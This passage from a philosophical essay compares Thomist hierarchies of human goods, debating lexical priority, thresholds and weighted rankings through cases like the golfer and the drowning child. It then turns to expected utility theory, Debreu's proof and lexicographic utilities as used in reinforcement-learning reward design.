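A starving person may therefore take a loaf from someone who has plenty. A parent should miss a friendly game of tennis to help a child prepare for an important exam, unless the friend has gone to great expense because of a promise to play. The need must also be truly urgent, so someone who wants money for their children's Christmas presents may not take it from a neighbour who plans to spend it on a garden, even if the children would be very upset.

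These principles are close to Aristotle's remark about necessities. They also weaken the inference, which the natural law blog The Underground Thomist attributes to the new natural law theorists, that no basic good is more important than another because none is a means to another. Long rejects the premise. Oderberg's examples show that the conclusion wouldn't follow anyway, since the exam can matter more than the tennis even if neither is for the sake of the other.

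Oderberg and some other traditional Thomists accept that some goods are subordinate to others, but he disagrees with them about which goods serve which. The Josias' *The So-Called "New Natural Law Theory"* holds that all other human goods serve the common good of the political community, although the community can't simply destroy them, because it depends on them. Goyette likewise argues that individuals belong to the community as parts to a whole. Oderberg, however, says that society exists so that people and families can attain their own goods. He thinks people should pay taxes out of what they don't need, but that civic goods should give way to what a family needs.

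### Authors who settle less

Alfonso Gómez-Lobo is harder to count as a traditional Thomist, since he builds on Finnis as well as Aquinas. His *Morality and the Human Goods* lists life, family, friendship, work and play, the experience of beauty, knowledge, and integrity. The list leaves out religion, so it has no place for Oderberg's supreme good. *A formulation of the Incommensurability Thesis* (2009), a blog post about the book, asks whether God takes precedence over everything else.

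Shea cites both Gómez-Lobo and Oderberg for the view that people can compare goods in context without a fixed, universal hierarchy. That view is consistent with Gómez-Lobo's incommensurability thesis if the thesis denies only that goods share a common unit of value.

Shea cites Benedict Ashley, a Dominican theologian, for an order of goods based on the structure of human powers. On such a view, the goods of the intellect rank above those of the body because the intellect is the higher power. The lower goods could be subordinate to the higher ones if the lower powers exist to serve the higher. But the order of the powers doesn't by itself determine how to trade their goods against one another.

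The evidence from other well-known writers is even less conclusive. Shea counts Henry Veatch and Ralph McInerny, the father of Daniel McInerny, as classical theorists, but that label covers several kinds of hierarchy. Furton (1994) takes the traditional side in *Restoring the Hierarchy of Values to Thomistic Natural Law*, and Constable (1996) replied to him in *The Problem of a Hierarchy of Values in Natural Law*. Both titles refer to a hierarchy of values, which could have any of the three structures.

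| Author | Order of goods | What decides conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Long | Subordination, with nobler goods closer to the ultimate end | Prudence, within moral limits |
| Oderberg | Religion supreme, the other basic goods equal | Necessity, urgency and duty |
| Gómez-Lobo | No fixed hierarchy | Comparison in context |
| Ashley | Follows the order of human powers | Open |
| Ralph McInerny, Veatch, Furton | A hierarchy that could have any of the three structures | Open |

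Daniel McInerny's account and Maritain's "infravalent" ends are both versions of subordination. No position in the table puts all the basic goods in lexical order or assigns them numerical weights.

### A mixed reading

These views suggest that the Thomist hierarchy may combine all three structures. Lower goods would serve higher ones at every level. God and grace would have something like lexical priority over created goods, and people would use prudence to weigh created goods against one another.

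There is good evidence for each part of this combination. Aquinas says that the active life serves the contemplative one, and that one person's grace is a greater good than all of nature. He also says that people should leave contemplation for practical work when needs are pressing. Oderberg comes closest to holding the whole combination, though he gives the supreme place to religion. Koons also comes close, since he gives harmony with God's will lexical priority and leaves many other comparisons to prudence.

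Contemplation, prayer and worship all concern God, but a person may interrupt them to feed a hungry neighbour, so these activities can't have lexical priority. Union with God through charity could have it, and the bishop keeps that union when he leaves his books. Aquinas quotes Gregory's view that people can reach heaven without the contemplative life, but not if they neglect the good they are able to do. Someone who prayed while a neighbour starved might therefore damage the union with God that prayer is for.

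On this version, the priority of God works mainly as a limit. People must never cut themselves off from God, whatever they would gain. Strict lexical priority would demand more, but Aquinas's remarks about risking one's body for a neighbour's soul suggest that he doesn't accept that stronger demand.

The Josias raises a different problem by claiming that someone who has God and all created goods has no more than someone who has God alone. Under lexical priority, the person with both would be better off, because the created goods would break the tie. The claim is a reply to Grisez, who argued in a 2005 lecture that the true end of human life is God's kingdom, which includes friendship with God and every other human good. So anyone who says that God has only lexical priority concedes to Grisez that friends and other created goods add something.

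Aristotle has an argument that might support The Josias. He says two goods together are usually more desirable than one, unless people want one for the sake of the other. For instance, recovering health and being healthy are together no more desirable than just being healthy. But recovery is a mere means to health, and Long and Oderberg deny that created goods are mere means to God. The Josias relies instead on the idea that created goods share in God's goodness, as a reflection in a mirror shares in a person's form without adding to it or taking anything away. This is subordination in the sense of sharing in a higher perfection, and it makes lexical priority unnecessary for anyone who already has God.

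The claim that prudence weighs created goods is plausible but has less support in Aquinas. His remarks about weighing need against closeness concern whom to help first, and when he compares goods, his exceptions concern necessities. Long could also say that prudence judges which created good will, in the circumstances, do more to bring a person closer to the ultimate end. This would still be subordination rather than an independent weighing of goods. Oderberg's principles of urgency fit the idea of weighing better, because they can favour the child's exam over the tennis regardless of which does more for religion.

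A mixed reading risks accommodating anything, because its defenders can assign each awkward passage to whichever structure suits it. But it would count against the reading if Aquinas had advised people with enough to live on to give up contemplation for great wealth, or to let a neighbour starve for the sake of a little more prayer. He gives neither piece of advice in these passages.

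## Whether a ranking crowds out lower goods or fails to guide choice

Traditional Thomists rank some goods above others but leave many conflicts between them to prudence. Critics can object that if people must always choose the higher good, they have no time left for the lower ones. They can also object that if prudence decides when to choose the higher good, the ranking doesn't seem to guide choice. The new natural law theorist Robert George combined these objections into a dilemma for anyone who believes in a hierarchy of goods.

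### George's dilemma

The dilemma comes from the earlier case of the golfer and the drowning child, which George (1992) uses in *Does the "Incommensurability Thesis" Imperil Common Sense Moral Judgements?* to answer a critic. The golfer could save the child at no risk to himself but would lose an hour's play, and everyone agrees that he must save the child.

According to McInerny, George thinks that ranking life as a higher good than play doesn't adequately explain why the rescue is required. If life's higher rank is enough to require the rescue, it also seems to require people to give up golf for famine relief and other lifesaving work in distant countries, which most people don't believe they must do. If the higher rank is only sometimes enough, defenders of the hierarchy need a principle for when it is, and George doesn't think the hierarchy supplies one.

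The problem is mainly about time. Saving the child takes an hour, but afterwards other people's lives are still in danger somewhere, so the golfer has the same reason to give up golf in the next free hour, and in the one after that.

George's own explanation has a similar problem. He says the Golden Rule requires the golfer to stop, but in a starving stranger's place, the golfer would want help too. George therefore has to say where the duty to help ends, just as his opponents do. The dilemma still needs an answer, but it isn't a problem only for people who rank goods.

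### Rawls on a single dominant end

In sections 83 and 84 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls criticizes the idea of a dominant end, a single aim to which a person subordinates every other. He understands its appeal, since people have many conflicting aims and no ready standard for comparing them. If all these aims were means to one end, the only obstacles to a rational decision would be missing information and difficult calculations.

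Rawls reads the dominant end as "at least lexically prior" to all other aims. His example is Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, whose dominant end was serving God. As Rawls describes him, Loyola thought this service was the only reason to prefer health to sickness or a long life to a short one. This view is stronger than lexical priority, because health doesn't count even as a tie-breaker between options that serve God equally well.

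Rawls admits that subordinating every aim to one end doesn't strictly violate the principles of rational choice. But he says it strikes us as "irrational, or more likely as mad", because human aims are of many kinds and a person who serves only one of them disfigures the self. This appeals to our judgments about good lives, which are less uniform than he suggests. A few pages earlier he says that saints and heroes, including people who devote themselves selflessly to a cause, are happy when their plans succeed. Few people would call such a life mad, though they might say that of someone who dropped every friend who didn't advance the cause.

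The other half of George's dilemma also appears in Rawls. Pursuing a definite dominant end, like power or wealth, above everything else is plainly inhuman. But when the dominant end is the service of God, believers often can't tell what God intends, so they have to balance principles against one another like everyone else.

Rawls thinks hedonists try to avoid both problems by choosing pleasure, which people can find in almost any activity. But he thinks that if pleasure is a feeling definite enough to measure, putting it above everything else is as unbalanced as a craving for power. Hedonists also have to compare short, intense pleasures with long, mild ones, and pleasures with pains. Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures are not worth one pain, and Rawls replies that this comparison relies on a standard more basic than pleasure or pain.

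This criticism applies to Loyola's view more than to subordination in general. Rawls says that a rational plan includes several ends that people want both for their own sakes and because they support one another. He therefore accepts subordinate ends and objects only to subordinating all other aims to a single one.

### The soldier's furlough

McInerny's reply to George starts from Aquinas's remark that a family or a political community is a whole made up of ordered parts. The members of such a whole can do things the whole doesn't do. A soldier, for example, can be on furlough while the army is not. The furlough still serves the army's victory, because it refreshes the soldier for duty.

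McInerny thinks golf is similar. The golfer plays for his own sake and also for the sake of the life he shares with his family and fellow citizens, so the common good, though higher, doesn't ordinarily compete with his game. But a fellow citizen's life is a necessary part of the common good, so when it is in danger, the golfer must give up his game for the common good.

This gives a sensible answer for the pond. The higher good takes priority when something necessary to it is in danger, and otherwise people are free to pursue lower goods. McInerny finds the same pattern in a medieval discussion of polygamy, in the Supplement to Aquinas's *Summa*. There, the primary end of marriage is having children and a secondary end is the couple's shared life. Polygamy doesn't prevent a man from having children, but it greatly hinders the shared life, so it is normally wrong. According to the Supplement,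 God still allowed it to the patriarchs when the need for children was overriding. In this example, the lower end has a real claim on people until the higher one is in danger.

McInerny's principle is less helpful with famine relief. A starving person in another country isn't the golfer's fellow citizen, so the principle as he states it doesn't require the golfer to help. The golfer may keep playing, but the principle would also seem to let a tourist walk past a drowning child abroad. If the common good includes everyone, some necessary part of it is always in jeopardy, and the golfer can never play. McInerny could add that the danger must be close by, or that the golfer must be the only person able to help. Those limits are reasonable, but they don't follow from the rank of the common good.

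The furlough also suggests a worrying way to decide how much golf to allow. An army that cared only about victory would give each soldier just the amount of leave that made him most effective, and a soldier who never tired would get none. McInerny can avoid this conclusion because he says the golfer plays partly for his own sake, but he doesn't say how much extra play that justifies.

He considers a similar objection, that ranking religion and contemplation highest implies people should spend all their time on them. He replies that religious duties don't cancel other duties, and that people should fit the hierarchy to their own talents and opportunities. Someone who can't study philosophy rigorously can still make contemplation their highest pursuit by reflecting on works of art, talking with friends or praying. This allows many different lives, but each person still has to work out how much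 time to give each good.

McInerny also borrows an argument from Mark Murphy, who agrees with George that the basic goods are incommensurable. Murphy points out that George himself tells people to form a plan of life that gives some basic goods priority over others. If George asks what a natural hierarchy requires of people, its defenders can answer that it requires the same things as a personal plan with the same structure.

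This is a good answer to the objection that a hierarchy can never guide choice. A scholar's decision to put truth first guides the scholar's choices and still leaves room for some golf. But a personal plan usually includes more than a ranking. The scholar may also have decided to write in the mornings, teach three days a week and keep Sundays free. A natural hierarchy doesn't include a timetable like this, so a person has to supply one. A plan for one's own life also doesn't settle what one owes to a drowning child.

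### A one-in-a-million chance

The dilemma is hardest for lexical priority, especially when people are unsure what their actions will achieve. Let p be the chance that someone survives under a plan and G the hours of golf the plan allows. A natural way to rank life lexically above golf is to compare plans by p first and use G only to break ties.

Suppose one plan gives a 99.9 per cent chance of survival and 20,000 hours of golf, enough for a lifetime. Another gives a 99.9001 per cent chance of survival and no golf. The chances differ by only one in a million, but the ranking places the second plan higher, and would do so even if the first offered a billion hours of golf.

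Almost everything people do slightly changes somebody's risk of death, so exact ties hardly ever happen and the value of golf almost never affects a choice. Driving to the course, for example, might kill a pedestrian. Some golf may keep the player healthy enough to help others, but then concern for life alone determines how much to play.

The same problem arises in public decisions. Shea mentions the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had to weigh the risk of infection against school, work, worship and time with friends. Anyone who put life lexically first would have kept a school closed as long as opening it would have caused even a tiny fraction of a death on average, however much the children were missing.

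A person who ignores all differences in chance below a certain size has given up strict lexical priority and adopted a threshold. A defender might say that people may treat two plans as tied when their chances differ by one in a million, because nobody can detect that difference. But being unable to tell which chance is higher is different from knowing that they are equal.

### Thresholds and the adding up of small risks

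Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise the problem of risk for theories that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences. In their example, a skier threatens several people's lives, perhaps unintentionally. Killing him would save them, but Jackson and Smith assume that an absolutist would forbid this if the threat were unintentional. The absolutist therefore has to say how sure one must be that the threat is intentional before killing him.

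Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extends the problem to lexical rankings of goods. One of his targets is Derek Parfit's suggestion that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Huemer imagines a donor who can give money either to an art school, which might produce a masterpiece, or to people whose lives are barely worth living. A believer in lexical priority could adopt any of these policies:

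- **No tolerance of risk.** Any chance of a masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief.
- **Full tolerance of risk.** The masterpiece has priority only if it is certain.
- **A threshold.** The masterpiece has priority only if its chance is above some level t.

If the donor tolerates no risk, all charitable money should go to the arts, because almost anybody, with enough training, has some chance of producing a masterpiece. If the donor demands certainty, the supposed priority never matters, because no donation is certain to produce a masterpiece. These results closely match the two sides of George's dilemma.

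Because small chances add up, a threshold can make two acts wrong separately but right together. In another of Huemer's cases, a donor has $20,000 and can support two struggling artists at $10,000 each. Suppose that the threshold t is 10 per cent and that each artist has an independent 9 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece. Considered separately, each gift is a mistake, because the chance is below the threshold and the poor would benefit greatly from the money. Together, the gifts give a chance of 1 − 0.91², or about 17 per cent, of at least one masterpiece, so the donor should make both.

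Prohibitions have the opposite problem. Suppose a golfer refuses to take more than a one in 10,000 risk of killing someone, and each trip to the course carries a risk of one in ten million, well within the limit. After 20 years of weekly golf, the total risk is slightly above the limit, so the series of trips is forbidden even though each trip is permissible.

The golfer could apply the threshold to whole series of actions. Huemer argues that this would make any large system of criminal justice impossible. Suppose courts may never accept more than a 1 per cent risk of punishing an innocent person, and convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000. A million convictions would include ten innocent people on average, so the risk of punishing at least one would be nearly 100 per cent.

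If each person counts only the risks they create themselves, the results are odd in another way. A juror who has already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need 99 per cent certainty in the next trial, while a new juror beside them would need only 95 per cent.

The limit could instead apply to the risk each individual faces, not the total risk. This would allow courts to operate, since any particular innocent person is unlikely to go to prison. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, each saving many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian. He can bomb a building whose 500 occupants are either all civilians or all combatants. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities, each with a million civilians, and destroy it.

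| Action | Highest risk to any one civilian | Average number of civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the brother | 10.1% | 0.1 |
| Bomb the building | 10% | 50 |
| Destroy a random city | 10% | 1,000,000 |

If nobody may impose a risk above 10 per cent on any individual, the soldier may not shoot the brother. But the soldier may destroy a city and kill a million people, because nobody knows in advance which million will die.

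### Limits on what a person wills

Thomists' most useful reply may be to apply the absolute rule only to what people intend. People then need not worry about every remote side effect, because a driver who might hit a pedestrian doesn't intend to. This also fits the reading of Aquinas in which God's priority works as a limit, so that nobody may sin for the sake of any other good.

Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain even of their own intentions. Huemer thinks an absolutist could deal with this by forbidding only conscious intentions, but he has a stronger objection. If the rule forbids harming the innocent but allows harming the guilty, someone may consciously intend to harm a particular person without knowing whether that person is innocent. The absolutist must then still decide how much risk of harming an innocent person to accept. The absolutist can't avoid this by applying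 the rule only when the person's innocence is part of the plan. A pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy doesn't care whether the inhabitants are innocent, so the rule would not cover his act, which is a standard example of what it is meant to forbid.

The objection is strong against rules about harming the innocent but weaker against some others. Whether speakers break a rule against lying depends mainly on whether they believe what they are saying, which they usually know. People may also usually know whether they are deliberately rejecting God. A lexical limit is therefore most defensible when an act's wrongness depends almost entirely on the agent's will.

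Such a limit leaves plenty of room for lower goods, since people can go all day without lying and still play golf. But it doesn't help them divide the day between golf, study and prayer when all three are permissible. It avoids crowding out lower goods by leaving most choices to be made on some other basis.

### A cap on the lower good

Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argue in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) that people who think no number of mild headaches could outweigh a life can still use ordinary expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. One way to do this is to cap the total value of the lower good, as an earlier formula capped the value of health:

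V = 10p + G/(G + 1000).

Here a life is worth 10, and golf can never be worth more than 1, however many hours someone plays. A certain rescue therefore beats any amount of golf. But small chances no longer crowd out everything else, because raising the chance of survival by one in a million adds only 0.00001, which is worth about 36 seconds of play to someone who would otherwise have none.

The formula also produces a threshold, so no one has to choose one separately. No amount of golf can outweigh a 10 per cent or greater chance of saving a life, but enough golf can outweigh any smaller chance.

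Small chances can still add up, but without the paradox of the two artists, because the formula ranks combinations of actions as wholes. Suppose doing A is better than not doing it, whether or not one also does B, and the same is true of B. Then doing both is better than doing either one alone, and doing either one alone is better than doing neither. So if each action is right whatever happens with the other, doing both must be right.

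However, this view is no longer lexical priority, because enough golf can make up for a small loss in the chance of survival. The cap is also hard to believe when many people are involved, since a stranger's first hour of golf is worth as much to that stranger however many others are playing.

### Enough rounds of golf to outweigh a life

Huemer prefers to drop infinite weights. If the certainty that an act will break a promise or harm someone gives a reason of weight W against it, a probability p that it will do so gives a reason of weight p × W. Justice and individual rights can still have so much weight that only extreme circumstances outweigh them.

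To apply this to the golfer, suppose that a life is worth a million hours of golf:

V = 1,000,000p + G.

He should try to save the child even if his chance of success is only one in a hundred, since that chance is worth 10,000 hours of golf. He may also drive to the course, because a one-in-ten-million risk of killing someone is only as bad as losing six minutes of play, and the drive gets him a four-hour round. The formula settles both cases without a further principle about jeopardy or thresholds.

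Famine relief can still crowd out golf under this formula, though. Suppose the golfer could work an hour's overtime and donate the pay, with a one-in-5,000 chance of saving someone's life. Under the formula, that chance is worth 200 hours of golf, so he should work. A more realistic formula would include the diminishing returns that Koons describes, making golf more valuable when he has little of it, and might leave him a few hours a month. But a weighted ranking that counts everyone's good equally can be nearly as demanding as a lexical one.

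Shea's point that relationships and circumstances also affect what people should do suggests that the child's life can be worth more than the game without the golfer having to stop whenever he could do more good elsewhere. This is plausible, but it depends on a limit to what people owe one another, which the weights don't provide.

Weighting has the opposite problem, because enough small goods can outweigh a life. Suppose rescuers could save a drowning child only by closing every golf course in a large country for a day, and 300,000 people would each lose a four-hour round. The total loss is 1.2 million hours, so by the formula, it is better to let the child drown, a conclusion most people find appalling.

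One response is to refuse to add up benefits to different people. *Incomparable Numbers* quotes the philosopher John Taurek, who wrote in 1977 that he could not think of people as objects whose values he could combine. He empathized with each person, and his concern rested on how much each cared about their own fate. In the golf case, the child stands to lose everything and each golfer at most an afternoon. But Taurek rejected adding even when all the losses are equally serious. He would not weigh the combined value of five people against the value of one, so he couldn't use the total to explain why saving five lives is better than saving one.

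A defender of weighting could instead raise the value of a life. If a life were worth a billion hours of golf, closing the golf courses for a day would be the right choice. But if each drive to the course carries a one in ten million risk of death, that risk would be as bad as losing 100 hours of golf, so nobody should drive there for a four-hour round. The drive is worthwhile only if a life is worth less than 40 million hours, and in that case ten million rounds outweigh a life. At a constant rate of exchange, nobody can allow the drive and also insist that no number of rounds could outweigh a life.

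This is also the best argument for accepting the unwelcome conclusion. Ten million such trips cause one death on average, and hardly anyone thinks golfers should stay at home for that reason. Critics can answer that leaving a particular child to drown is worse than allowing a small risk to fall on everyone. This answer has some merit, since the golfers also share the risks of a society where people drive. But Huemer's soldier example shows that it is incomplete, because choosing a city at random doesn't make destroying it acceptable.

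Koons weighs goods without a common unit, which avoids a fixed rate of exchange. He thinks anyone with a rational and uncorrupted mind can see at once that a child's life is worth more than a trivial instance of play, and this judgment doesn't imply that 300,000 such instances would be worth more than the life. Risk again causes difficulty, as it did with the knee operation. Suppose people can rank the gaps between outcomes but not measure them. A successful rescue does far more good than the lost hour of golf would have done, so the golfer should try whenever he is more likely to succeed than to fail. If the chance of success is only one in three, the ranking doesn't determine whether he should try, though he surely should.

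### What the golfer has to decide for himself

Only weighted ranking can both give lower goods a constant influence and settle every case. But it requires an exact rate of exchange between life and play, at which enough play outweighs a life, and it may still require the golfer to give up most of their free time. Subordination avoids that rate and protects ordinary pursuits, but it relies on prudence to judge when the higher good is in jeopardy. Defenders of lexical priority can avoid both crowding out lower goods and failing to guide choice only by treating it as a limit on what people may will, or by replacing it with a cap on lower goods.

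People who want to avoid a rate of exchange can also give the higher good a limited claim on their time. The golfer might volunteer with a rescue service every Saturday, help in any emergency he comes across and play on Sundays without guilt. This claim is definite enough to guide him and small enough to meet. Rawls thought the demands of the earlier principles of justice should have both features. But the golfer still has to explain why one day a week is enough and decide what to do when the rescue service is short of volunteers on a Sunday.

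## What a utility function can and cannot represent

Formulas such as V = 1,000,000p + G settle the golfer's choices by giving every option a number, which is possible only if the golfer's ranking meets certain conditions. Mathematicians and economists worked out the main ones in the 1940s and 1950s, and computer scientists have since extended them to agents that act over many steps.

### The four axioms

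A utility function assigns higher numbers to better options. When the options involve no risk, only the order of the numbers matters, so V = 3√K + √H and V² represent the same ranking of plans, although the gaps between their numbers differ.

With risk, the gaps matter too. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that expected utility theory fits a person's preferences between lotteries exactly when those preferences satisfy four axioms:

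1. **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** If the person prefers A to B, they also prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same probabilities.
4. **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between having B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

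Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate independence with two coins that have the same chance of landing heads. One yields an apple on heads, the other a banana, and both yield chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, however likely heads is, because the coins differ only in what heads yields.

Continuity makes it possible to assign numerical utilities. In the earlier example of the damaged knee, let the cure have a utility of 1 and the loss of the leg a utility of 0. If the patient is indifferent between keeping the limp and having an operation with an 80 per cent chance of a cure and a 20 per cent chance of losing the leg, the limp has a utility of 0.8. The gap in utility between the limp and the loss of the leg is then four times the gap between the cure and the limp. Koons thought many risky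 decisions require this kind of cardinal measure.

The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) therefore compares rewards to the words of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole set of rewards expresses.

Some natural law theorists would reject the first axiom. If two options aren't equal and neither is better, no pair of numbers can represent them, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But a set of utility functions can represent the earlier example, in which someone was unsure whether three units of health would make up for one of knowledge. The set contains every formula wK + H with w between 1 and 5, and one plan counts as better than another only if every formula gives it a higher value. Five units of health are then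 enough to make up for one of knowledge, and one unit is too few. With three units, some formulas give the health a higher value and others give the knowledge a higher value, and the same is true with three and a tenth.

### What adding goods up requires

An additive ranking gives each good its own term:

V = f(K) + g(H).

The formula 3√K + √H, where K is knowledge and H is health, is additive. The terms of an additive formula can be nonlinear, as they are here, but the value of an extra unit of health can't depend on how much knowledge the person has.

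With three or more goods, people can violate this restriction even when nothing is uncertain. For example, someone may give up an hour of reading for an hour of tennis when a friend is in town but not otherwise. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that a continuous ranking of three or more goods has an additive form if the ranking of different amounts of any group of them never depends on the fixed amounts of the rest. With only two goods, an additive form requires a different condition.

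Lotteries impose a further test. Compare two coin tosses:

- The first yields nine units of both goods on heads and one unit of both on tails.
- The second yields nine units of knowledge and one of health on heads, and one of knowledge and nine of health on tails.

One fair coin toss gives either nine units of both goods or one unit of both. A second gives nine units of one good and one of the other, with the coin deciding which. The additive formula V scores the first toss's outcomes 12 and 4 and the second's 10 and 6, so both tosses average 8. A cautious person might still prefer the second toss, because it never leaves them short of both goods. Using the square root of V as the utility function represents this caution, since the averages become about 2.73 and 2.81 while every choice without risk stays the same. Two people can therefore make the same choices when there is no risk and still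 disagree about gambles.

Valuing several goods doesn't by itself rule out representing their combined value with a single number. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes this point about theories that explain motivation by several drives, each with its own target level. A fixed function can combine the drives into one number, even if their weights vary with the circumstances, as long as the circumstances are described fully enough to account for the variation.

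### Why no single number captures lexical priority

Lexical priority can't have a utility function when both goods vary continuously. Debreu showed this in 1954, and Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, a set of lecture notes for economics students, gives a short version of the proof. Applied to knowledge and health, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some function u represents the lexical ranking. For each amount of knowledge K, more health breaks the tie, so u(K, 1) is greater than u(K, 0). Between these two numbers there is an interval.
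2. If K′ is greater than K, even by very little, then (K′, 0) ranks above (K, 1). The whole interval for K′ therefore lies above the whole interval for K.
3. So every amount of knowledge has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap.
4. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of whole numbers. Choosing one from each interval assigns a different fraction to every amount of knowledge.
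5. But there aren't enough fractions. Mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list, whereas no such list can include every point on a continuous scale. So u can't exist.

The proof assumes nothing about the form of u, so it rules out sums, products and every other formula, even for choices that involve no risk.

It does depend on continuous amounts. Dean also proves that a utility function always exists when someone can list all the options. The method is to take them one at a time and give each a number that fits between those of its neighbours. If knowledge comes only in whole units, for instance, this formula works for any amount of health:

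V = K + H/(H + 1).

Three units of knowledge and a thousand of health score about 3.999, while four units of knowledge and no health score 4. People and computers distinguish only finitely many amounts of any good, so Debreu's proof is less of an obstacle in practice than it first appears.

### A finite imitation that fails under risk

A simpler case has twenty outcomes. Let a be 0 or 1, let b be a whole number from 0 to 9, and let a have lexical priority over b. The formula 10a + b ranks every outcome correctly, because the worst outcome with a = 1 scores 10 and the best with a = 0 scores 9.

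Suppose the choice is between (0, 9) for certain and a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 0). The formula gives the certain option 9 and the coin toss an average of 5, so it ranks the certain option higher. Someone who gives lexical priority to a under risk too prefers the coin toss, because only the coin toss offers a chance of a = 1.

A larger weight still fails, but only at smaller probabilities. With 1,000,000a + b, the formula gives the wrong ranking when the chance of (1, 0) is below nine in a million. No weight works for every lottery, because the preferences violate continuity. The lottery is better than (0, 9) if it gives any chance of (1, 0), however small, and worse if it gives none, so no probability makes the two equally good.

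If the available probabilities come in steps of at least one in a thousand, though, any weight above 9,000 is enough. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) accept in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a single reward may work for a specific task in a known, fixed environment. The designer has to know the environment first, because a weight that is large enough for one set of options may be too small for another.

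*The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) gives an example in which a large finite weight eventually fails. An agent can press a red button, which always gives a reward of 1, or a blue button, which gives an infinite reward on its first, second, fourth and eighth presses, and on every later power of two. Suppose a designer replaces the infinite reward with a million. After blue press number 1,048,576, the next blue reward takes another 1,048,576 presses, and pressing red that many times would give more than a million. The agent therefore switches to red, although by the original rewards it should keep pressing blue.

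The designer could make the finite rewards grow with the waiting time. Alexander replies that this amounts to writing the right answer into the reward, which is possible only because the environment is so simple. He also concludes that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to obtain more reward, will probably not produce general intelligence if its rewards are ordinary numbers. That doesn't follow, because a system can learn to reason about infinite quantities without receiving any as rewards.

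His analysis also reveals a weakness in formulas like K + H/(H + 1), which rank certain outcomes correctly but limit how much the lower good can add to the score. The 1,001st unit of health adds only about a millionth. A small error in estimating the scores would outweigh that difference, even if the person cared about that unit as much as the first.

*Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) covers a related case where failure ends the game. A designer might want the score to change smoothly, to give the same ranking when all payoffs are multiplied by a constant, and to favour the better chance of survival even as the difference in chances shrinks towards zero. No single score can do all three and still respond to performance when the chances of survival differ. Scale matters because, in the earlier example, a weight of 10,000 on a is enough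 to rank a ahead of b when a changes in steps of one in a thousand and b stops at 9, but not when b is measured in smaller units and runs to 9,000.

### Utilities as lists of numbers

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that preferences that satisfy the first three axioms but not continuity can still be represented by expected utility, if each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of a single number. To compare two lotteries, we average each entry of the list separately and then compare the averages lexically, starting with the first.

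For the twenty outcomes above, the list is (a, b). The coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 0) averages (0.5, 0), which ranks above (0, 9) because its first entry is larger.

The theorem applies to any preferences that satisfy the first three axioms, including those that aren't deliberately lexical. Either an ordinary utility function or a lexical list can represent them. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) adds that with n possible outcomes, a list never needs more than n − 1 entries.

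Suppose, for example, that a gamble can end in ruin, modest wealth or riches. Each gamble is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three outcomes, and the closer the point is to a corner, the likelier that outcome. Gambles with the same chance of ruin lie on a straight line. A person who fears ruin above all first compares gambles by which line they are on, preferring a lower chance of ruin. If ordinary expected utility ranked the lines this way, all the gambles on a line would tie. Here a second number ranks them by expected wealth. Two different gambles can't tie on both numbers, so a third is unnecessary.

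Blume and colleagues take from the economist John Chipman a policy of first minimizing the chance of ruin and then maximizing expected wealth. Someone following this policy should choose ten pounds for certain over a gamble with a 99.9 per cent chance of a million pounds and a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin.

When there are infinitely many outcomes, the list of utilities may have to be infinite unless preferences satisfy an extra axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite list and no such axiom, then apply it to sequences of events of any length. There are infinitely many such sequences, so their most general result seems to need an additional assumption.

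The lower entries in a list mean less than they seem to. The lists (K, H) and (K, H + 5K) give the same ranking, because the second entry matters only when two plans have equal K, and then 5K adds the same amount to both. So we can't tell from the second number how much of it comes from health and how much from knowledge.

Whether reason requires continuity is a separate question. Blume and colleagues report the view that economists may have adopted the assumption more for mathematical convenience than because behaviour supports it. The golfers' willingness to drive to the course is good evidence against putting life lexically first, but it doesn't show that everyone who puts some good lexically first is irrational.

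### Putting safety first

Hausner's theorem doesn't specify how many entries a particular ranking needs. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a simple case that needs exactly two. They assume one outcome is so bad that a lottery with any chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. They call this axiom Safety First and assume continuity only among the safe outcomes.

As stated, the axiom compares a risky lottery with a safe one. Independence extends it to two risky lotteries. If one carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster and the other a 1 per cent chance, they share a 1 per cent chance, which should not affect the comparison. When that shared chance is removed, only the first lottery is still risky, so it is worse. People with these preferences therefore minimize the chance of disaster before they consider anything else.

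The resulting utilities are (−1, 0) for disaster and (0, u) for a safe outcome, where u is the outcome's ordinary utility. When these are averaged over a lottery, the first entry is the negative of the probability of disaster. The second is the probability of safety multiplied by the average utility of the safe outcomes, and it correctly ranks lotteries that have the same probability of disaster.

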